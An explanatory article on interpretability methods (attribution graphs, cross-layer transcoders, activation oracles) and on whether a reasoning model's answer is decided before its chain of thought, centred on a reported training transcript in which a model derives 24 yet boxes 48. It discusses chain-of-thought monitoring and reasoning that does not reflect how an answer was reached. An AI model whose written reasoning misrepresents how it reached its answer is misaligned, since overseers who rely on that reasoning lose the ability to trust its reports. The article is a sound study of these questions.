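# Attribution graphs and activation oracles: finding where a language model's output was decided before its reasoning began

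## How a model gets from a prompt to an answer, and what "decided" can mean

Attribution graphs and activation oracles are two methods from interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. An attribution graph is a diagram that traces one piece of a large language model's output back to the internal signals that contributed to it. An activation oracle is a second language model, trained to take the first model's internal numbers as input and answer questions about them in words. Both methods bear on whether a model that writes pages of reasoning before its answer already favoured that answer once it had processed the prompt.

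Many current models write text, called the reasoning or chain of thought, between the user's prompt and the final answer. People read this text to learn why the model answered as it did, so it matters whether the answer was decided before the reasoning began. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers should monitor the reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, and they give two reasons to expect it to be informative. The first is that a model needs the text as working memory on hard tasks. The second is that even on easier tasks a model tends to write down what it is doing, though this gives much less assurance that the text shows how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) raises the possibility that written steps are sometimes "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".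 Someone who checks such steps for errors is checking text that did not produce the answer. In a transcript Anthropic has published, a model works out 24 and then answers 48.

### One question, followed to its answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. The model completed it with 27.

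It begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or symbols. Here the tokens might be "assert", "(", "4", "+" and so on, though the exact cut varies from model to model. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, the embedding. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. A layer is one round of processing, and a large model has dozens of them (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put it, the residual stream is simply a sum:

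$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \Delta_t^{(k)}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position, $x_t^{(0)}$ is its embedding, and $\Delta_t^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ adds at that position. The numbers a model computes at one token and one layer are called an activation. Most studies of early decisions record the activation vector $x_t^{(\ell)}$, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

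Each layer has two parts. One part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. The other, attention, moves information between tokens. At token $t$, attention computes a weight for each token $s$ that it may look at, and adds up what those tokens offer in proportion to the weights:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

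The query $q_t$, the key $k_s$ and the value $v_s$ are linear functions of the residual stream at their own token, and $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The weight $\alpha_{ts}$ is large when the query at $t$ matches the key at $s$, and the weights at each token $t$ sum to one. The token "==" gets all its information about the 4, the 5 and the 3 through attention.

A model's activations are easier to describe as features than as raw numbers. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Researchers learn features in a separate step because most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. On this prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "4 + 5" with two opposite effects. By default, they make the model more likely to write "9". When other features indicate that a multiplication is still to come, they also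 feed into a computation that treats 9 as an intermediate result. An early decision is possible because the model can do both steps of arithmetic while processing the prompt, reaching 27 without writing a 9.

After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

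The model then samples one token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how often it draws less likely tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.6 as a value that makes text more focused and 1.2 as one that makes it more varied. The model adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

Now suppose the user had asked for reasoning first. The model might write "4 + 5 is 9, and 9 times 3 is 27", and then answer 27. The 9 is now in the text, so later tokens can attend to it. The final 27 may come from the written steps, from a result the model had already computed by the end of the prompt, or from both, and the transcript would look the same in each case.

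### Attention looks only backwards

The whole subject depends on the condition $s \le t$ in the attention sum. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, imposed this condition on the part of the network that generates text. It set the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes that position's weight zero. The MLP works within a single token, so later text cannot affect a token's activations through it either. The activations at the prompt's tokens therefore depend only on the prompt. The model computes them before any reasoning token exists, and nothing it writes afterwards changes them.

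Attention is causal, so later tokens don't change a model's activations at earlier positions. As *Cartridges* (2025) explains, this lets a system process the prompt once, store its keys and values, and reuse them for every token it generates. It also let Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, run finished transcripts back through their models in one pass and recover the activations from just before the first reasoning token.

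Later tokens may or may not read these early activations. The attention weight on a prompt token can be large or close to zero, and it differs between layers and between the many attention heads that run in parallel within each layer. So an answer-like signal at the end of the prompt may go unused. Attention in a given layer also reads only what lower layers produced at earlier tokens, so whatever the top layer adds at a prompt token can reach later tokens only through the word the model samples there. More generally, Korbak and colleagues state that written text is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones, and that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through it. The model can compute a product like $(4+5) \times 3$ within its layers, but presumably not a long proof.

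Apart from rounding differences, the prompt activations are identical in every run on the same prompt, and randomness enters only when the model samples tokens. Suppose that 100 runs on one prompt end with 24 sixty times and with 48 forty times. Nothing in the prompt activations distinguishes the sixty runs from the forty, so even the best possible predictor that sees only those activations would be right in sixty. The activations can favour 24, but the answer in any one run depends on which tokens the model samples along the way. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* shows that, with a 3% chance of an implausible token at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and the model conditions on it from then on.

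### Three meanings of "decided"

Here $x$ is the prompt, $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer and prompt token (usually the last token), $r$ is the reasoning and $a$ is the final answer. "The answer was decided before the reasoning began" can mean at least three things, and studies that use the phrase do not all test the same one.

The answer is **decodable** if a simple function $g$, fitted on other prompts, predicts it from $h$ better than a suitable baseline does:

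$$\Pr[\,g(h) = a\,] > \text{baseline}$$

Such a function is called a probe. It needs a careful baseline because $h$ contains the question, so a powerful enough $g$ could work out the answer itself, and even a weak one may pick up on wording that hints at the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) handles the second problem by comparing its probe with a predictor that sees only the text. The task was to choose between intervening and abstaining, and the measure was AUROC (also written AUC), the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe reached 0.664 and the text-only predictor 0.631, a gap well inside the error bars. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. In a mode without reasoning, it reached 0.997 at the same prompt position as the 0.664 result, so a weak probe or a badly chosen token is unlikely to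 explain that low score.

The early activation is **used** if changing it changes the answer:

$$\Pr(a \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(h := h')) \neq \Pr(a \mid x)$$

The "do" means that an experimenter replaces $h$ with $h'$ and lets the model recompute everything downstream. Taken literally, this condition is too easy to satisfy. If the experimenter replaces the activations for the 4 with those for a 6, a working model will answer 33 instead of 27, which only shows that its answer depends on the question. A more informative test changes only the part of $h$ from which the probe predicted the answer, and checks that a random change of the same size has less effect. Even then, the effect may pass through the reasoning (a different $h$ leads to a different $r$, which leads to a different $a$) or bypass it. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to hold $r$ fixed.

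Published experiments often fall somewhat short of this. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, flipped many answers by steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations). But they added it at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens, and they acknowledge that part of the effect may come from steering the answer tokens. A failure to change the answer would also be hard to interpret, since several prompt tokens may hold the same information, and overwriting one would leave it in the others.

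The answer is **settled** if it stays the same when someone removes the reasoning or contradicts it:

$$a(x, \varnothing) = a(x, r) = a(x, \tilde r)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is no reasoning, $r$ is the model's own reasoning, and $\tilde r$ is reasoning that argues for a different answer. With sampling, "equal" means that the same answer dominates in all three conditions. This definition does not involve $h$, so an experimenter can test it without looking inside the model. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested the effect of removing reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced an answer, and compared the series $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. They did not test $\tilde r$, so an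 answer that never changed in their data has not been shown to be settled under the full definition.

The numbers in the table are invented to show how an answer can be "decided" in one of the three senses but not in another. Both questions have the correct answer "yes". The first is whether the sentence "Julius Caesar checked his wristwatch" contains an anachronism, and two different models answer it. The second is whether $17 \times 24 + 389$ exceeds 790. Each count is out of 100 sampled runs, and the last column gives a probe's accuracy over many similar yes-or-no questions.

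| Invented case | "Yes" with no reasoning | "Yes" after the model's own reasoning | "Yes" after reasoning for "no" | Probe accuracy from $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristwatch, first model | 96 | 97 | 30 | 95% |
| Wristwatch, second model | 96 | 97 | 94 | 95% |
| Arithmetic | 53 | 97 | 5 | 54% |

In the first row, the answer is decodable and stays the same when the reasoning is removed, but contrary reasoning changes it in most runs. Only the answer in the second row is settled. Neither a probe nor an experiment that only deletes the reasoning can distinguish the two cases.

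The arithmetic row has the same 97 as the others for a quite different reason. The sum is 797, and sound working keeps arriving at it. Slip in the false step "17 × 24 is 398" and the total becomes 787, so the answer turns to "no". How often an answer appears across sampled runs is an average over the reasonings the model might write:

$$\Pr(a \mid x) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid x)\,\Pr(a \mid x, r)$$

This can be close to one because the answer follows whatever the reasoning says, or because nearly every chain of reasoning the model writes leads to the same answer. Agreement among samples does not distinguish between these explanations, so it does not establish that the answer was decided in advance.

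None of this shows whether the model uses the early activation. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that erasing the answer-predicting part of $h$ in the first row changes the answer in only 2 of 100 runs, even though the probe is right 95% of the time. The model may then be working the answer out again from the other prompt tokens.

Real results resemble the first row more than one might expect. Cox and colleagues tested five small models on spotting anachronisms, and their probes reached an AUC between 0.988 and 1.000 before any reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of the answers flipped in every model. Deleting the reasoning had much less effect. Across all four of their tasks, it flipped at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task. They treat deletion as the direct test of whether the answer came before the reasoning,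 and misleading reasoning as a separate test of whether that answer can be overridden. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn where an answer came from. The second test is needed to learn whether the reasoning can still change the answer, but the model would probably not have written the planted text itself, and it may have a separate habit of deferring to such text.

Their logic task is closer to the arithmetic row. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, got 65.4% right without reasoning and 89.6% with it, so the reasoning clearly helped. The probe still scored 0.878. Apparently an activation can contain a fair hint of an answer before the model can give that answer reliably, so a high probe score alone doesn't show that the model has decided.

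## A case report: a model that worked out 24 and answered 48

The transcript in which a model works out 24 and answers 48 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model released in February 2026. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, published with the model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the transcript during training, while working on a problem about the area of a triangle XYZ. Anthropic presents it as an example of answer thrashing, its name for reasoning that alternates between two candidate answers. Anthropic had seen similarly conflicted reasoning while training an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5.

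### One line of algebra and fourteen 48s

Anthropic does not print the problem itself. The published transcript starts near the end of the solution and has seven cuts. By then the model has an equation for $S$, evidently the area, and needs only one more step:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S = (-12)\times(-2) = 24$$

The model first writes $S = 48$, with a tick beside it and a remark that this is interesting. A little later it multiplies the numbers, gets 24 and accepts that result. It then gives a final answer of 48 cm².

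The model notes the mismatch at once ("I keep writing 48 by accident") but keeps returning to 48 after correcting itself. It apologises, gives 48, writes "NO" and gives 24. It writes in capitals that it has just typed 48 again, suggests that a demon has possessed it, and proposes to accept 48 and move on. Further down it settles on 48, calls that a joke, gives 24, and gives 48 again in the next sentence. In the last printed line of the reasoning, it writes that it will type 48 in its response because its fingers are possessed.

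The response to the user is two sentences long. In the first, the model multiplies both sides by $-2$ and gets $S = 24$. In the second, it gives the area as 48 cm², with the number in the box that marks a final answer in mathematics problems.

In the printed parts, 48 appears thirteen times in the reasoning and once in the box, while 24 appears five times in the reasoning and once in the response. The first 48 comes before the first 24, so the model did not simply reach 24 and then switch to 48. Someone who read the reasoning to the end would have expected the answer 48 and would also have seen a sound derivation of 24. They would still not have learned where the 48 came from, since the possible causes the model gave were an accident, a demon and its fingers.

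### The wrong training label

Anthropic attributes the model's behavior to training that rewarded 48 more than the correct answer, 24. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score can depend on a stored answer, called the label. Anthropic often found answer thrashing on problems that, like this one, had incorrect labels.

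A textbook version of the training rule makes it easier to see how a bad label could produce such an odd transcript. (Anthropic does not specify the algorithm it used.) After an attempt with reasoning $r$ and answer $a$ on a problem $x$, the model's weights $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \Pr(r \mid x) + \log \Pr(a \mid x, r)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward for this attempt and $b$ is the typical reward. Suppose the model derives 24, writes 48 anyway, and the grader looks only at the final answer. Then $R$ is high. The second logarithm makes the model more likely to answer 48 after reasoning that reached 24, and the first makes that reasoning itself more likely, including any stray 48s in it. Nothing in the rule checks that the answer follows from the working. Meanwhile, thousands of correctly labelled problems would go on rewarding sound algebra.

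On this account, the model learns both an internalised answer to one particular problem and correct reasoning that contradicts it. Anthropic writes that the label "seems to have set up a conflict" between the two. The company did not observe distressed reasoning of this kind in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to arise appreciably often outside training. That fits the explanation, since an ordinary user is unlikely to ask one of the mislabelled problems.

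### Two readings of the problem statement

A wrong label explains why the model might tend to answer 48, but not how that tendency affects the model's computation as it works on the problem. Anthropic therefore applied an attribution graph and an activation oracle to the transcript, and interpreted the results as evidence that the model had memorised a wrong answer.

Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace the model's "48" answer back to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement. The activations at the problem's tokens were complete before the model began reasoning, so the confused reasoning that followed cannot have made the feature active there.

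For the second reading, Anthropic gave an activation oracle the activation at a token from the problem statement. The oracle produced explanations like "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48" (the ellipsis is in the original). Anthropic had trained this oracle to write 256 tokens of free text about any activation it receives, so nobody had to ask it for the answer.

The graph connects something present at the problem statement to the output, and the oracle's description suggests that it is a remembered answer to a familiar problem. The graph alone would also be consistent with a quick miscalculation made while reading, or with a problem statement that contains the number 48. A reader can't check the second possibility without seeing the problem.

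However, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods would be, because the oracle is itself a fine-tuned early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If that version had already trained on this problem, the oracle could have recognised it and supplied the 48 from its own memory.

Anthropic also found emotion-related features active during answer thrashing, including one for panic and anxiety. But that feature was active in many long chains of thought with no expressed distress.

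### What the published account leaves out

Anthropic covers the two readings in one short paragraph of a system card more than 200 pages long, and claims only that they support its interpretation. That claim is reasonable, but the paragraph omits much of what a reader would need to work out where the answer was decided.

Anthropic does not specify which 48 it traced. "The model's '48' answer" most naturally means the one in the box, but there are thirteen others. If the graph starts from the first 48, it shows that something at the problem statement helped cause the first slip. If it starts from the boxed 48, the result is more surprising, because the problem statement would still have been contributing directly after all that back-and-forth, even though the model had many nearby 48s to copy.

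The card also omits the graph for the 48. For another episode, in which a tool returned 492 and the model reported 491, Anthropic included a schematic showing two competing routes to the output. Without the graph for the 48, a reader can't tell whether the "say 48" feature accounted for most of the answer or a small part of it, what supported 24, or how much of the computation the graph left unexplained.

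Anthropic also doesn't report an intervention. The obvious experiment would be to switch off the "say 48" feature at the problem statement and see whether the model answers 24. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic suppressed directions related to the model's awareness of being tested and compared the effect with that of suppressing random control directions. Without a similar experiment here, the graph gives reason to think the model used the early activation, but doesn't confirm that changing the activation would change the answer.

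Anthropic gives just as little detail about the oracle reading. It does not name the token or the layer, or say how many explanations it generated or how many mentioned 48. In a different test in the card, it took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model grade the oracle's output, so it could report a rate. For this case it gives one quotation and no control, such as the same oracle's output on a similar problem whose stored answer was correct.

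Finally, this is a single transcript, and the account does not include how often the model answers 48 on repeated attempts at the problem. A model that boxes 48 in 95 of 100 attempts and one that boxes it in 5 could both have produced this text.

### Three places where the error could arise

The training label, the model's recall of 48 when it read the problem, and the 48s it wrote in its reasoning are separate possible causes of its answer, and all three may well have contributed.

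The label is the best documented, because Anthropic can look it up. It is the origin of the error in the sense an engineer would care about, because training would not have rewarded 48 if the stored answer had been 24. But the label affected this attempt only through the weights, which were set before the attempt began. Training on it could have led the model to recall 48 on sight, to slip at the last step of the algebra, or both.

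The two internal readings suggest that the model recalled 48 as it read the problem. If recall is enough to produce the answer, the model should say 48 when it has to answer immediately, with no reasoning. It should also keep answering 48 when someone edits its reasoning so that every 48 becomes 24. Changing the lengths in the problem would also be a useful check, because a model that had memorised 48 might still give it after a small change in the numbers, whereas a miscalculation should give some other wrong answer. Anthropic does not report any of these tests.

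The 48s in the transcript could have influenced the final answer more than the readings suggest. Later tokens can attend to every 48 in the text, and by the end the model had also written down a plan to answer 48. A language model tends to continue the patterns in its text, and in this text the model repeatedly corrected itself to 24 and then returned to 48. So a fairly weak influence from the problem statement might have been enough to cause the first error, which the reasoning then kept going. In that case, an attempt in which the model happened to sample 24 at the first opportunity might have ended with 24 as the boxed answer. An experimenter could test this by cutting the transcript just before the first 48, inserting 24 and letting the model continue.

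The transcript is at best an imperfect natural test of whether the answer was already settled. The model correctly derived 24 and still answered 48. That boxed answer contradicts the algebra, but it matches the last plan the model stated in its reasoning, which was to give up and answer 48.

Together, the label, the graph and the oracle make it likely that the model favoured 48 before it began to reason. They don't establish whether 48 was already certain to be its final answer.

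### Later reports of the same behaviour

Anthropic has revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, with corrections dated up to 6 March 2026. The corrections change a few benchmark scores, add links and tidy the wording. They don't change the account of answer thrashing or add any analysis of the answer 48.

More cases appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company offered only to selected partners in April. In these too, the model announces one word, writes another, notices, and fails again. Anthropic estimates that answer thrashing occurred in on the order of 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than with Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly one transcript in 3,000 for the older model.

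Anthropic had blamed wrong labels for the thrashing, but it then found new cases where there was no final answer to mislabel, such as variable names in code. It concluded that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour, which makes the 48 look like one instance of a broader pattern. An investigator may not always find signs of the behaviour at the problem statement, because the model may start to favour a memorised variable name only when it reaches the relevant line of code.

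In most of the cases in Claude Mythos Preview, the model recovered and gave the user the right output, even after repeatedly writing the wrong word. Occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as an empty list. Anthropic reports no attribution graph or oracle reading for these cases, so we can't tell from them whether the pull toward the wrong word was weaker in the transcripts that ended with the right output.

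Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes sustained uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with answer thrashing. The company counts it when a model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. In the published example, Claude Opus 5 finds two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and switches between them 30 times before committing to one. The model had an argument for each of those answers, whereas in the triangle problem it had none for 48.

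The rates are not comparable either. Sustained uncertainty never appeared in more than 4% of the transcripts Anthropic sampled from the later training of Claude Opus 5, but its rate passed 10% early in the training of Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are hundreds of times higher than the estimate for answer thrashing, but most of the transcripts they include are not cases of answer thrashing. A grader that only counts reversals would probably flag the triangle transcript too, so its count cannot distinguish a model that is unsure of the answer from one that keeps writing an answer it has already rejected.

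## How an attribution graph is built and read

In March 2025, almost a year before Anthropic reported using an attribution graph on the triangle problem, its researchers published their method for building these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They developed it on a research model with 18 layers and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the work is training a second network to imitate the model's MLPs, which researchers must do before they analyze any prompt. Tracing an answer through the MLPs themselves is hard for two reasons. Single neurons are difficult to interpret, and an MLP's output is a nonlinear function of its input, so there is no unique way to divide the output among its causes.

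### Training features to imitate the MLPs

The second network is a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. It can therefore substitute for the MLP's computation. A sparse autoencoder, another common tool for learning features, reconstructs the activation it receives, which helps describe what that activation contains. "Cross-layer" means that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

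At layer $\ell$, the transcoder multiplies the residual stream $x^{(\ell)}$ at a token by an encoder matrix and applies a threshold:

$$f^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(\ell)}\, x^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The result $f^{(\ell)}$ lists how active each feature is. Each row of the encoder matrix holds the pattern to which one feature responds. JumpReLU leaves a number alone if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so most features are exactly zero at any given token. Decoder matrices then convert the active features into a prediction of the MLP's output $y^{(\ell)}$:

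$$\hat y^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(k\to\ell)} f^{(k)}$$

Training adjusts both sets of matrices to minimise the sum of two penalties:

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\big\|\hat y^{(\ell)} - y^{(\ell)}\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{(\ell)}\|\, f_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The first penalty is for inaccurate predictions, and the second is for active features, each weighted by the size of its decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at one, a very active feature adds little more to the second penalty than a moderately active one, so this penalty roughly counts the active features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and a low count, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

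Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest ones, an average of 88 features were active at each token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, so the features leave a noticeable part of the MLPs' output unexplained, and a larger part in the more capable model. Training the transcoders takes a lot of compute, but researchers only have to do it once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

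### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well it imitates the original by comparing the two models' most likely next tokens. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, these tokens matched on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, such as the end of a stock phrase, so the match rate on ordinary text is presumably higher.

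The plain replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. They freeze the attention weights $\alpha_{ts}$ at the values the original model computed on that prompt. They also freeze the normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before a layer uses it.

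The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt because the error nodes make up for whatever the features miss. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from it.

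Freezing has a useful consequence. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold on each feature, so the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The graph draws each contribution as an edge:

$$A_{i\to j} = f_i\, w_{i\to j}, \qquad u_j = \sum_i A_{i\to j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{i\to j}$ is its effective weight on the target. If $j$ is a feature, $u_j$ is the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold. If $j$ is an output token, $u_j$ is the score $z_j$ that the model converts into a probability, which researchers call a logit. The effective weight is

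$$w_{i\to j} = \sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} \big(W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{(\ell_i\to\ell)}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_j}\, W_{\mathrm{enc},j}$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the layers of the two features. Reading from left to right, feature $i$ writes its decoder vector into the residual stream, the matrix $J$ carries it to the target's token and layer, and feature $j$ picks up whatever matches its encoder pattern. $J$ adds up all the routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A route through a head multiplies the signal by that head's frozen attention weight, so a feature at the problem statement can have a large effective weight on the final token only if some head attended in that direction.

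The finished graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the likely outputs. Embedding and error nodes have only outgoing edges, so an explanation that traces an output back through the graph has to stop at them.

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt `The National Digital Analytics Group (N`, which it completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contribute to features that promote a word's first letter in the right position. Those features contribute to a "say DAG" feature, which raises the logit for "DAG". A "say 48" feature is likewise labeled for the token it promotes.

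### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers estimate each node's influence on the output through every path. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges so that the inputs to each node sum to one, and put the results in a matrix $N$. The matrix $N^2$ then covers paths of two steps, $N^3$ paths of three steps, and so on:

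$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges between them that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

The pruning threshold determines how much of the explanation the graph keeps. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which is high when little of the input to the important nodes comes from errors or from nodes that pruning removed. On another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes 0.70, and one with 27 nodes 0.58. The small diagrams in published case studies leave out still more, because researchers choose which of the remaining nodes to show.

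A researcher then labels each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active and looking at the tokens it promotes. The researcher groups features with similar roles into a supernode. In the acronym graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so they form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried could handle the range of cases.

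### A worked graph for 48 against 24

Suppose a model is about to write its boxed answer to a problem like the triangle one, and that 48 and 24 are each a single token. An investigator wants to know why the model prefers 48. The best starting point is the difference between the two tokens' logits, because anything that raises both logits equally, such as a feature for "a number comes next", cancels out. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) supports graphs that start from such a difference. The numbers below are invented.

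| Source | Calculation | Contribution to (logit of 48 − logit of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| "Say 48" feature at the problem statement | 6 × 0.5 | +3.0 |
| 48s already written in the reasoning | | +0.8 |
| Reasoning that supports 24 | | −2.0 |
| Error nodes | | +0.2 |
| Total | | +2.0 |

The prompt feature has an activation of 6 and an effective weight of 0.5, so it adds 3.0 to the difference. The total of 2.0 means that, at a temperature of 1, the model is $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$ times as likely to write 48 as 24. If these are the only realistic candidates, 48 has a probability of about 88%.

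Without the prompt feature, the total would be −1.0 and the probability of 48 would fall to about 27%. The model would then favour 24, so on these numbers the 48s in the reasoning would not have been enough by themselves to make it favour 48.

The error nodes matter little here because 0.2 is small compared with the total. If they had contributed +2.5 and the prompt feature +0.7, the total would be the same, but most of the support for 48 would be unexplained. The table covers only the last step into the output, so to learn why the prompt feature was active, the investigator would have to follow its incoming edges, which might lead to the words of the problem or end at an error node.

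### Testing the prediction on the original model

The −1.0 comes from the local replacement model, and the original model may behave differently when someone changes the feature. Ameisen and colleagues check such predictions by intervening on the original model. They multiply a feature's activation by some factor, work out how that changes its contribution to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and hold those outputs fixed at the new values. The layers after that range run normally, except that the attention weights stay at their original values.

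In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete `calc: 36+59=`. The graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph, and the last digit matched that of 9 plus 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same pattern (6 plus 6) would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

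They also switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others most. The size of an effect is harder to predict. One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original moved in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

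Frozen attention makes part of these tests almost certain to succeed, which matters for a claim about 48. The edge from the prompt feature to the output is a linear effect along fixed routes, so an experiment that keeps those routes fixed will nearly always confirm it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the effects further down a chain as the real test. For the graph above, a more demanding experiment would let the model recompute its attention with the prompt feature turned off.

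The second is the strength of the intervention. Researchers often have to push a feature well below zero before the output changes. When Hanna and colleagues made Gemma 2 name Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their usual values. In the worked graph, setting the prompt feature to zero gives a total of −1.0, and multiplying it by −1 gives −4.0. If setting the feature to zero is enough to produce 24, the graph's estimate was about right, but if it takes a factor of −4, the model probably also carries the same information in other features, or the graph has overstated this feature's effect.

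### The graph holds the written reasoning fixed

A graph covers one output token and treats all the text before it as given, which is its most important limit for this subject. In a graph for the boxed answer, the problem and the model's reasoning are both just earlier tokens. If the model wrote "48" halfway through its reasoning, that 48 enters the graph as an embedding, with no incoming edges to show why the model wrote it.

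The graph includes some of the influence that runs through the reasoning. An attention head may carry information from the prompt feature to a reasoning token, where it may activate a feature in a later layer that the final token attends to. The edges can capture this path because it lies entirely in the activations. They leave out the prompt feature's effect on which words the model sampled.

In a second graph with invented numbers, the prompt feature contributes only +0.1 and the 48s in the reasoning contribute +3.7. The other two contributions are unchanged, so the total is again 2.0. Switching off the prompt feature at the final step lowers the probability of 48 from 88% to 87%. An investigator might conclude that 48 came from the reasoning and that the prompt feature was irrelevant.

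But the feature may be what led the model to write those 48s. Suppose that the model writes stray 48s in 60 of 100 attempts when the feature is active throughout, and in 5 of 100 when someone switches it off before the reasoning begins. Without stray 48s in the text, the model answers 48 only about 15% of the time. The two experiments then give very different results:

| Experiment | 48s per 100 runs, feature active | 48s per 100 runs, feature off |
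|---|---|---|
| Same transcript, final token only | 88 | 87 |
| Model writes new reasoning each time | 59 | 19 |

An attribution graph for the final token helps explain $\Pr(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer $a$ given the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $r$ in the transcript. An early feature can also change $\Pr(r \mid x)$, the probability that the model writes that reasoning, but this graph cannot measure that effect.

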